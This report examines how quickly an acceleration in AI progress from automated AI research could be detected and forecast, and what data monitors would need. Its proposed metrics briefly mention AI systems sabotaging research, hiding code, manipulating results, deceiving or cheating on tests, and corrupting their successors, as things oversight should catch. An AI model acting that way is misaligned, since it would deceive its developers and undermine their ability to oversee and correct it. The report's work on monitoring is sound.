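The simulations assume that scores are available as soon as a model exists, but developers hold models back before release, and testing takes time. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but METR did not include it in its time-horizon chart until May, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). METR's private conclusions about Mythos 5.2 took 47 days to become public. Allowing 47 days for release and two weeks for testing adds about two months to the delay. The public would then learn of a doubling in overall progress after about seven months, and of a doubling in software progress alone after about a year.

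In the feedback model described earlier, software progress took between 5 and 58 months to go from twice its old pace to three times, and in several cases this was shorter than these delays. But if the pace rises gradually, the extra gain starts to build up before the pace has doubled. The next table therefore applies the 6-point alarm line to an acceleration that begins at the old pace. As before, r is the strength of the feedback and p measures how much extra labour speeds up progress. Software is assumed to supply half of the index's normal rise.

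| Baseline doubling time | p | r | Software pace when the extra gain reaches 6 points | Time left until 3 times the old pace | Time left after a two-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1 | 1.2 | 1.6× | 30 months | 28 months |
| 12 months | 1 | 2 | 2.4× | 3 months | 1 month |
| 3 months | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.7× | 22 months | 20 months |
| 3 months | 0.3 | 2 | 2.7× | 1 month | None |

If the feedback is weak, a public index could give more than a year's warning before software progress reaches Davidson's danger line. If the feedback is strong, the warning comes a few weeks before that point or after it.

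The size of individual advances also matters. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) calculates how soon an ideal observer could tell steady progress from an intelligence explosion. The observer sees every advance when it happens, knows the normal rate of advances, and makes a single decision with a 5% chance of error. The modeled explosion ends when progress becomes infinite and the model breaks down.

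| Improvement from each advance | Advances needed | Average time to a decision | Average time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| 100% | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |

These times depend on the paper's illustrative assumptions, including that software initially doubles every 4.5 months, and Li and colleagues stress that the times are not forecasts. They are still useful for showing that a change of pace can be detected sooner when progress comes from many small advances than from a few large ones, because an observer has to wait for enough advances to arrive. A new model combines many small advances into one large step, so people who see only releases lose much of this early information. A real monitor would also check repeatedly, so it would need a stricter standard of evidence to avoid more false alarms.

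### The debate over Claude Mythos Preview

The pace of progress is hard to judge from one model, as Claude Mythos Preview showed. It scored about 161 on Anthropic's internal index, compared with 152 for Opus 4.6 two months earlier and 145 for Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Anthropic calculated that the trend became 1.86 times as steep if the change came at Opus 4.5, or 4.28 times as steep if it came at Opus 4.6.

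*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposed a common threshold for AI companies of five times the normal pace, sustained for at least three months. It also compared Mythos Preview directly with each of the earlier models, and found that progress was 2.66 times as fast as normal since Opus 4.5 and 3.29 times as fast since Opus 4.6. Both figures are below the threshold, and the second covers too short a period to count.

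The shorter comparison is also much less reliable. If each score has a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of 4.2 points. Over 61 days, an error of that size would shift the estimated pace by 25 points a year, more than the normal pace of about 16. Over the 134 days since Opus 4.5, it would shift the estimate by about 12.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered four explanations for the high score. First, it might be a fluke, or Anthropic might be catching up after falling behind. Second, Anthropic might have used an unusually large amount of training compute, which it couldn't keep increasing at that rate. Third, AI might be learning general skills for long tasks, which would make further progress on such tasks easier. Fourth, AI might already be making Anthropic's researchers much more productive.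 Todd found the first two most plausible and doubted the fourth, because the reported productivity gains were too small to explain the jump.

Telling a one-off jump from a lasting acceleration takes longer than noticing that something has changed. Suppose the pace may have doubled, and a model released five months later scores 6 points above the old trend. After another five months, new models should still be 6 points above the trend if the gain was a one-off, but 12 points above it if the pace has doubled. The two predictions differ by two standard deviations only at that point, ten months after the acceleration began.

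Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the old trend. This counted against a general acceleration, but Opus 4.7 was probably a smaller model, and Mythos Preview had had little time to contribute to its development. Todd suggested watching several indicators over the following three months, but in the example a jump and a doubled pace would differ by only 3.5 points after three months, or little more than one standard deviation. A jump alone became unlikely only in November, when METR published evidence from unreleased models.

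### What would shorten the delay

Access to internal models removes the wait for release and provides more data. It also stops a company from avoiding a threshold by delaying a release, which Anterola and colleagues see as a reason for outside audits.

Measuring more often also speeds up detection. In its note, Forethought asks companies to measure software progress every two months. Suppose the pace in the example doubles on a known date, and the monitor estimates the new slope from all the models tested since then. To have a 90% chance of detecting the change with the two-standard-deviation rule, the monitor needs six months of monthly tests or eight months of tests every two months. With a test every six months, it needs a year.

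These figures assume that the tests' errors are independent. Testing the same model twice reduces measurement error, but it doesn't correct for a model that is unusually good or bad for its generation. Checkpoints, the copies of a model that a developer saves during training, can show within weeks that a new training run is reaching the same loss with less compute than the previous one, months before anyone could test the finished model. But they all come from one run, so they aren't independent measurements and don't correct for an unusual model either.

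Combining indicators can reduce noise further. If four indicators had independent errors, each with a scatter equivalent to 3 index points, their average would have a scatter of 1.5 points, and the extra gain would reach two standard deviations in 2.6 months instead of 5.1. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, it would take 4.1 months. Todd's list included time horizons, the next models' scores, estimates of researchers' productivity, Anthropic's revenue and chip rental prices. Revenue and chip prices measure AI progress less directly, but their errors have little to do with benchmarks.

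Indicators can also be less independent than they look. Todd contrasted Mythos Preview's score on Anthropic's index, which was well above the trend, with an outside estimate of its score on Epoch AI's index, which was on trend. A commenter pointed out that the estimate was converted from Anthropic's own scores. The two results were based on the same data, so neither could confirm or contradict the other.

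### When the acceleration is sudden

A test of past trends can't detect an acceleration that a new model is about to cause. As Anterola and colleagues point out, a model's score reflects research done before the model was available to help.

Suppose a company fully automates its research and its software progress immediately becomes eight times as fast, which is Forethought's median estimate. Overall progress would then be 4.5 times as fast, and the extra gain, 49 points a year, would reach the 6-point line in six weeks. If release and testing took another two months, the public would learn of the change after three and a half months. By then the company would have made as much software progress as it used to make in 28 months. The delay would be longer if no new model was ready to test after six weeks.

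Davidson's second warning sign is meant for this case, because a company can test what a model can do before researchers use it widely. For example, if a model can't do five of the ten research tasks in his test on its own, the company could assume that it won't speed up progress much. The company should give the model the best available tools, so that the test doesn't underestimate it. The company could start with an easy test and replace it with a harder one when models come close to passing.

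A test that is easily triggered will produce false alarms, but the company can investigate them quickly. Davidson proposes giving a few employees access to the model and measuring its effect on their productivity with a randomised trial and a survey. A trial can compare many tasks within weeks, whereas measuring a trend requires several new models. A missed warning is harder to correct, because the company may discover it only after the model has sped up the company's research.

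## How well can the pace be forecast?

Measurements of the pace arrive months after the research they describe, so anyone who wants to act before a dangerous acceleration has to rely partly on forecasts. Anthropic relied on a forecast when it declared in November 2026 that it had met its own threshold. A regulator would want to know how fast AI will improve over the next few months to decide how often to test it. It would also want to know when a company is likely to cross a threshold, so that safeguards are ready by then.

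A regulator would also need conditional forecasts. Davidson, for example, wanted forecasts of how fast a company could go if it put everything into capabilities or had ten times the compute. A company's current pace can understate how fast it could go, because it can change its priorities quickly. It might double its compute for experiments by serving fewer customers. According to *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), this would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast in a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

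Forecasts for larger changes depend more on the forecasting model. Under Cotra's formula, which gives labour and experimental compute equal weight, ten times the experimental compute makes software progress √10, or 3.2, times as fast. If labour and compute substitute poorly, as in the earlier harmonic-mean example, software progress is 1.8 times as fast. If software supplied half of earlier progress and training compute grows as before, overall progress would be 2.1 times as fast in the first case, which would meet Anthropic's threshold, and 1.4 times as fast in the second, which would not.

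### Extending a trend

The simplest way to forecast is to assume that a trend will continue, but the same data can fit very different trends. Suppose the best time horizon was 1.5 hours 16 months ago and is 24 hours now. It has doubled four times, or once every four months if the trend is exponential. A trend in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before would fit the data almost as well. The four doublings would then have taken 4.65, 4.19, 3.77 and 3.39 months, which also add up to 16.

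Over those 16 months the two curves never differ by more than 16%. The error in a single measurement can be far larger. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. So no analyst could use past data to distinguish the curves, even though they diverge soon afterward.

| Time from now | Doubling every 4 months | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
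| 6 months | 68 hours | 101 hours |
| 12 months | 192 hours | 640 hours |
| 24 months | 1,536 hours | About 600,000 hours |

After about 30 months the second curve reaches infinity. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives an argument for something like this. Very long projects usually break down into shorter tasks, so if AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some might manage the project while others did the pieces, and together they could make progress on projects of any length. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well enough might itself take two months.

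Forecasters also have to decide which period's trend to extend. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) recalls that he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, and that progress then stayed on the new one. He also hadn't fully appreciated that a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

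### Simulating the research process

A structural model calculates the pace from the inputs to research, so it can represent AI speeding up its own development. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, maintains one such model. The model starts with projections of a leading company's human workforce and compute. It then uses the current capability of AI to estimate how many coding tasks AI can do and how much coding labour people and AI supply together.

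Coding labour and experimental compute determine how many experiments the company can run. Research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, determines how much it learns from them. The results improve the software, with diminishing returns, and better software and training compute together produce a more capable AI. That AI does more of the research, and the cycle repeats. Since August 2026 the model has also included a delay before the company benefits from better software, because a new AI must first be trained. This makes very fast accelerations less likely.

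The forecasters are unsure of most of the model's inputs, so they run it with many combinations of values and count how often it reaches each milestone by a given date. They originally tied one milestone, full automation of coding, to a time horizon, but nobody knows which horizon would be long enough, or whether any would be. They have since added two other methods, one based on company revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up coding.

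A simplified version of the coding method shows how much the forecast dates depend on the assumed doubling time. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimated in August that AI made coding twice as fast, and that a 20-fold speed-up would correspond to full automation. He assumed that the speed-up minus 1 doubles every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so coding would be fully automated in the spring of 2028. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, which Anthropic's staff surveys suggested, it would take 15 months.

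### The revision of November 2026

The AI Futures Project's forecasts changed a lot in 2026. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. That milestone is reached roughly when a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.

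Five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

METR's estimates imply that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. If the overall pace has doubled but would be 1.2 times the old pace without AI, AI's contribution is 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Lifland and colleagues therefore tried several other methods.

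| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per index point | July or December 2027 |
| The full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

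The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them use data from the same company and several assume that METR's estimate is right. METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration by a factor of only 1.3. If AI caused 80% of that, it would have contributed a factor of 1.2, and the case for a large revision would be much weaker.

The February date is also less reliable than the others. To get it, Lifland and colleagues discarded every run that didn't match the new evidence. They had thought such a large speed-up very unlikely, so the remaining runs use combinations of values they had recently considered far-fetched. The surprise might instead mean that the model is wrong, in which case filtering its runs won't fix it. When they added a second condition, that AI had made progress only 1.2 times as fast in May, the forecast became slower. They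 looked for what had gone wrong with the model but reached no firm conclusion.

Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings at first, but came to think people were revising their forecasts too quickly. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as a major cause, but not faster growth in experimental compute. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips, so he expects that experimental compute mattered about as much as AI assistance.

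He also doubts the uplift that Anthropic's staff report. By his calculation, even a sevenfold uplift would mean that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. When OpenAI surveyed its own researchers, the median respondent would give up 40% of their headcount, or 30% of their team's compute, to keep using the latest models instead of GPT-5.2. He calculates an uplift of about 1.3 from this answer. But GPT-5.2 was already useful, so the answer measures only the gain since that model.

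In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now expects AI to automate AI research much sooner than he previously did, but is only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating. He thinks a twofold acceleration rules out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks, though compute could still become a bottleneck later. If Tadepalli is right that experimental compute also grew faster, even those claims might hold. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

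### Asking panels of forecasters

A panel can consider evidence that no forecasting model includes. METR (2025) ran a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, to find out which test results would change people's minds about an acceleration in AI progress. The participants were eight people with experience in AI research or forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with an excellent record of forecasting on general questions.

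They estimated the chance that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Overall progress would have to be three times as fast. If software supplied half of the earlier progress and compute kept growing at its old pace, software would have to improve five times as fast, which is a much higher threshold than Anthropic's.

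| Condition | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI beats human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The condition more than doubled the superforecasters' median but hardly changed the experts'. Neither group thought it would be very informative if AI beat people at day-long research tasks, since many expected that by 2027 anyway. This suggests that a monitor should invest in month-long tests, despite their cost. The groups disagreed much more about the consequences of an acceleration. For each of four extreme events, including disasters on the scale of COVID, the experts' median was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The study is only suggestive, because it had few participants and some of them seem to have understood the questions differently.

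The institute also runs a much larger panel. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of this panel from April and May. When the survey opened, the longest time horizon at 80% reliability was 1.5 hours. The experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, and the superforecasters' was 3.5 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

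The experts' longer forecasts were odder because they implied a slowdown. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December requires horizons to double about every seven months, which is the long-run trend. But the experts' median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030, which implies that a doubling after 2026 would take more than two years. If horizons doubled every seven months from the Mythos Preview figure, they would reach eight hours in early 2027.

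The experts' median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2050, if it arrives this century. The survey's definition of AGI was AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all desk work at a reasonable cost. The AI Futures Project puts a similar milestone more than two decades earlier. The survey came before METR's assessment, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a gap. The next survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, covered catastrophes, cybercrime and when a major government would restrict the release of a model.

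AI may soon make forecasting panels cheap enough to consult every week. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found no significant difference between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI forecasters. But those results are for ordinary questions. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasts, which a regulator would especially need, among the types that AI has not yet been shown to do well.

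### How earlier forecasts turned out

On January 14, 2026, Cotra forecast that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. By March 5 she thought this was much too conservative, because Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, and she guessed that the year-end horizon would be over 100 hours. In November METR measured the best public models at up to 27 hours on its new tasks. If the horizon kept doubling at the latest rate, it would reach about 35 hours by the end of December, which is within her January range and far below her March guess. The comparison is rough because METR had changed the tasks, but her January forecast may turn out to be the better one.

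Greenblatt has been surprised in both directions. His forecast for 2026, a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times, was at or below the bottom of METR's range. A year earlier he had seen reasonably good arguments for very fast progress, perhaps an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours, and Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, concluded that the very fast progress hadn't happened.

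He had also expected horizons on software tasks whose results are easy to check to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, they were about 20 times as long. Whether a time-horizon forecast is right can therefore depend on the tasks used to measure the horizon.

Groups have done well on some measures. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts of 421 people for the end of 2025 with the results.

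| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

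These forecasters expected faster progress than most, and half thought machines would outperform people at every task by 2030. Panels with more typical views did worse. In late 2025, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* expected AI to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. That was five of only 15 problems, and one reader pointed out that earlier models had already solved three between them.

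Expertise doesn't seem to make forecasts much more accurate. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts from 2022 on 38 questions and found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would not solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of them in September 2026.

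A forecast can be too fast on benchmarks but too slow on other measures. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later revised to 75%. But AI's contribution to research, the feedback that matters most for an intelligence explosion, is now five months ahead of the scenario by METR's estimate.

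AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts four of five settled predictions by public figures as misses. The misses include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and one by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI would write 90% of code. The Ledger selects the most prominent predictions, and it grades those that come true late the same as those that never do. Todd, who takes the delay into account, finds company leaders only slightly too optimistic, since developments they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

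The date when a company will cross a threshold also depends on politics. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviewed Kokotajlo's earlier scenario *What 2026 Looks Like* and found that most of its technical predictions had held up but most of its political and cultural ones had not. A forecast of the date is therefore more useful if it states which policy it assumes, so that a change of policy doesn't make a good technical forecast look wrong.

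### Registering and scoring developers' forecasts

Developers should be able to forecast their own progress better than outsiders, because they know which training runs they have planned and how their experiments are going. Anthropic showed METR some of its forecasts, but it can't build a public track record from unpublished ones. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for predicting powerful AI by early 2027, but argues that a more precise prediction that included intermediate steps would have been better.

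A developer could register its forecasts with an auditor before each major training run. The forecasts might cover the new model's score on a capability index, the gain in compute efficiency, and the chance that overall progress will double within six months. If the numbers are sensitive, the developer could publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the document and some random text. Nobody could work out the forecasts from the code, but any later change to the document would produce a different code. The developer could reveal the forecasts once they would no longer help its competitors.

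For a yes-or-no question, the auditor could use the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a developer gives a 20% chance that its pace will double, and an outside panel gives 50%. The developer scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if the pace doubles and 0.04 if it doesn't. The panel scores 0.25 either way. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium-level problem by the end of 2027, which scores 0.86.

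One bad score proves little, because someone who correctly gives events a 4% chance will still see one in 25 of them happen. The auditor would need dozens of forecasts, preferably on questions that resolve within months. It should also compare the developer's average score with that of a simple trend line, because a developer that can't beat the trend line hasn't shown any special insight into its own future.

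Numerical forecasts need a different score. If a forecaster gives a range from l to u, and α is the stated chance that the result will fall outside it, then:

interval score = (u − l) + (2 / α) × distance of the result outside the range

Wide ranges and misses both raise the score. Cotra's January range of 15 to 40 hours left a 40% chance that the result would fall outside it, so 2 / α is 5. Time horizons grow by doubling, so it makes sense to measure distances in doublings. Her range is 1.4 doublings wide, and a result of 27 hours falls inside it, so she would score 1.4. A range of 30 to 60 hours is narrower, at 1 doubling, but misses 27 hours by 0.15 doublings, so it would score 1 + 5 × 0.15 = 1.8. If the result had been 100 hours, Cotra would have scored 8.

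A company gets its best expected result on both scores by reporting the probability it believes. If it believes the chance of doubling its pace is 40% and reports 40%, its expected Brier score is 0.24. If it reports 10%, its expected score worsens to 0.33. That is a small penalty for a company that wants to avoid scrutiny, so scoring can expose a habit of understating the probability but won't necessarily prevent it.

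A developer can also influence the result, for instance by finishing a model a week after the deadline. The auditor could make this harder by choosing the questions itself and scoring whatever internal models exist on a fixed date. It should also specify the benchmarks in advance, because changing the tasks can change whether a forecast counts as right, as may happen with Cotra's forecast.

Conditional forecasts are the hardest to score, because the condition may never come true. No company will drop all its other work to find out how fast its AI software could progress. But a company could forecast how much faster a research team would progress with twice the compute, then check the forecast with a randomised trial like the one proposed in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. If the company misjudged the effect of doubling the compute, a regulator would have reason to distrust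 its forecast for a tenfold increase.

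## Which data would a monitor need, and who holds them?

Anyone who measures a company's pace of software progress or scores its forecasts has to know what happened inside the company. Some of the data are public, and companies share more in confidence with evaluators and governments. The most direct evidence, such as experimental results and the scores of unreleased models, usually stays with the developers.

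### What anyone can look up

Epoch AI maintains the main public databases. One covers more than 3,200 AI systems since 1950 and records their training compute, size, cost and hardware. Others cover chip sales, more than 500 large computing clusters, and AI companies' revenue, funding and staff. Epoch AI also tracks data centre construction through building permits. The largest data centres take about two years to build, so permits give early notice of growth in compute.

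Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey that uses Epoch AI's list of notable models, cautions that the list is hand-picked and incomplete.

Outsiders can only roughly estimate how much compute a company uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) does this for five developers, all American or American-owned, using financial filings, analysts' estimates, the developers' statements about electrical power and Epoch's own study of data centres. It estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a common Nvidia chip, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. The range for Google DeepMind is wider, at 1.0 to 2.5 million, because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and other products. Reported figures suggest that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between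 research and serving customers, but they don't show how much of the research half ran AI agents.

Other public evidence is more indirect. Job postings and professional profiles show roughly how many researchers a company is hiring. Papers can show how much AI contributes to a field. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, 25% of new mathematics papers posted online in August 2026 acknowledged the use of AI, up from 4% in April. The same count would be less useful for AI research, because companies don't publish much of their best work.

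Epoch AI also found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, had recently been doubling about every month. This could be an early sign of automation, but doubling the use of agents doesn't double research output. The trend can't last, since a year of monthly doublings would be a 4,096-fold increase.

### What companies share in confidence

Evaluators can see data that companies won't publish, as METR did at Anthropic. Governments can receive confidential data too. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that they develop systems for receiving it, possibly as industry-wide totals.

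Aggregate figures protect company secrets but can hide an acceleration at one company. Suppose five companies each improve their compute efficiency threefold a year, and one of them then speeds up to ninefold a year. On a logarithmic scale, that company's pace doubles, but the average across all five rises by only 20%. A government agency would therefore need each company's figure, even if it published only the average.

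### Fourteen measures of automated research

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for AI research automation and its effects. They group the metrics by data source: experiments on AI, surveys of staff, records of daily operations, and information about how the company is organised. The table gives their ratings of how feasible each metric is to collect and how sensitive the results are.

| Group | Metric | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
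|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | AI's scores on AI research tasks | High | Low |
| Experiments | AI alone compared with people and mixed teams | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Experiments | Share of staged sabotage that oversight catches | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| Experiments | Tests for deception, sabotage and cheating | High | Low to moderate |
| Experiments | Gains in compute efficiency | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
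| Surveys | Staff views on AI use and productivity | High | Low |
| Surveys | AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | High |
| Operations | How researchers spend their time | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Operations | Defects in AI's work, by level of review | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Operations | Attempts by AI to subvert research | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
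| Organisation | Researcher headcount and performance | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| Organisation | Division of compute | Moderate to high | High |
| Organisation | Compute's share of research spending | High | Moderate |
| Organisation | Actions AI may take, and the approval each needs | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

Gains in compute efficiency are the most direct measure of software progress on this list. Chan and colleagues define the metric as the yearly percentage cut in the compute needed for a fixed level of performance, but percentages make an acceleration hard to see. A threefold yearly improvement in efficiency cuts the compute needed by 67%, and doubling that pace, to ninefold a year, cuts it by 89%. Reporting the improvement factor would be clearer.

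The cost depends on how many extra models the company has to train. Chan and colleagues suggest saving money by focusing on improvements made after pretraining, but this would miss an acceleration in pretraining like OpenAI's in 2026. The metric can also mislead because old abilities may get cheaper while the best models stop improving. Chan and colleagues rate the metric's sensitivity as low to moderate because they expect leading companies to publish their gains to attract customers and staff. But Anthropic redacted METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, which suggests that companies consider the figure more sensitive.

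Records of how researchers spend their time could show automation as it happens. Chan and colleagues propose software that uses AI to classify what is on a researcher's screen and reports the share of time spent on each activity. A shift from writing code to directing AI would be strong evidence of automation. Old records would also have improved Kwa's estimate of labour uplift, which depended heavily on how much time researchers used to spend coding. The main obstacle is privacy, since employees may object to software that watches their screens. The records also leave out thinking done away from the computer, and how researchers spend their time can change just because the company has changed its plans.

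Companies can easily report headcount because they already keep staff records, but details such as salaries are sensitive. Chan and colleagues would count researchers by team and leave out staff who build products or work in marketing or law. Automation should eventually reduce headcount, but at first a company may hire more people, because each researcher becomes more valuable as long as AI still needs people for some essential tasks. Headcount is therefore a poor early warning of automation. It is more useful for checking whether hiring explains an acceleration, as one Anthropic researcher believed.

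How a company divides its compute gives better evidence of AI's role. As AI agents do more of the research, a company should use more compute to run them internally. Comparing this with the compute that serves customers helps distinguish automation from general growth. The same records would show whether compute for experiments had grown faster. Tadepalli thinks such growth may explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. Companies already track compute to control costs, but they would need software to sort jobs into common categories. The data are highly sensitive because they reveal a company's resources and strategy.

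This metric can understate automation when chips get better at running agents. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing power grew 2.6-fold. If a company's chips improved at the same rate, its agents could do about 1.8 times as much work with the same amount of compute.

### Compute as a share of research spending

When AI takes over work from people, a company should spend relatively more on compute and less on salaries. Chan and colleagues measure this as:

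compute share = research compute costs / total research spending × 100%

Accountants already record these costs, so the calculation is easy. The invented figures below, in billions of dollars, show why the result is hard to interpret.

| Case | Training and experiments | Internal AI agents | Staff | Other | Compute share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 60% |
| Agents do more research | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 71% |
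| One larger training run | 9 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 71% |
| Compute prices rise by two-thirds | 8.3 | 1.7 | 3 | 1 | 71% |
| Agents do more, and staff pay rises | 5 | 5 | 5.7 | 1 | 60% |

Only two of the four changes involve more automation, and in one of those the share stays the same. To tell the cases apart, a monitor would need data on how compute is divided.

Epoch AI has broken down the spending of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Excluding the cost of serving customers, research compute made up about 59% of Anthropic's expenses in 2025, 60% of Z.ai's in the first half of that year and 51% of MiniMax's in the first nine months. Compute's share of research spending is probably higher, because these totals include some costs unrelated to research. The similar figures for Anthropic and Z.ai don't mean that their research was equally automated, so a monitor should look at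 changes within a company.

### How much of the research AI does

Developers could also report AI's share of the work directly, if they agreed on how to describe the work. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), named after a US government database of occupations, lists more than 60 research tasks and rates how far AI automates each one, from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it works with little or no human involvement. At level 3, AI does large parts of the task under close direction. At level 4, it completes most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises and approves the result.

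Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed in September 2026 that the public track AI's share of research, the oversight of AI agents and the division of compute. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that Anthropic used Epoch AI's scale to measure AI's share of research. As of August, Claude was leading 26% of the company's research and development work, and AI was at level 3 or above on the scale in more than 90% of that work. OpenAI has published similar data, including how often people had to intervene in agents' work. Neither company has proposed a value at which it would limit automation.

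These ratings are subjective, and a small change in the share can have a large effect. Suppose people spend no time on the work AI does, and everything else takes them as long as before. If AI's share is measured by the time the work would take people, then:

labour uplift = 1 / (1 − AI's share)

Raising the share from 26% to 31% increases the uplift from 1.35 to 1.45, but raising it from 90% to 95% doubles the uplift from 10 to 20. Chan and colleagues similarly warn that automating one last human task could greatly speed up progress but hardly change the metrics.

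### A minimum set of reports

A monitor could start with the seven items below, which combine Chan and colleagues' metrics with Epoch AI's task list and Davidson's proposal to measure software progress every two months.

| Report | Common definition | When | Danger it could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tasks | Same tasks, with the best available tools | Before wide use inside the company | A new model about to cause a sudden acceleration |
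| Capability of internal models | Same tests and spending limit, dated by when most staff got access | Each new model | Rapid progress hidden by delayed releases |
| Compute efficiency | Factor gained over the last recipe and a fixed older one, at two or more scales | Every two months | Software progress that chip counts miss |
| Division of compute | Operations used for training, experiments, testing, internal agents and customers | Every three months | A shift of resources into capabilities or automated research |
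| AI's share of research | Epoch AI's scale, weighted by the time people would need | Every three months | Gradual automation that could start to feed on itself |
| Researchers' numbers and time | By team, including contractors | Every three months | Human review falling behind AI's output |
| Attempts by AI to subvert research | Sabotage, hidden code or manipulated results, whether or not they succeed | Within days | AI corrupting its successors or the measurements |

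The first item is the main leading indicator. Most of the others measure automation or progress that has already happened, and Chan and colleagues warn that much of the time to intervene may already be gone when such metrics look worrying.

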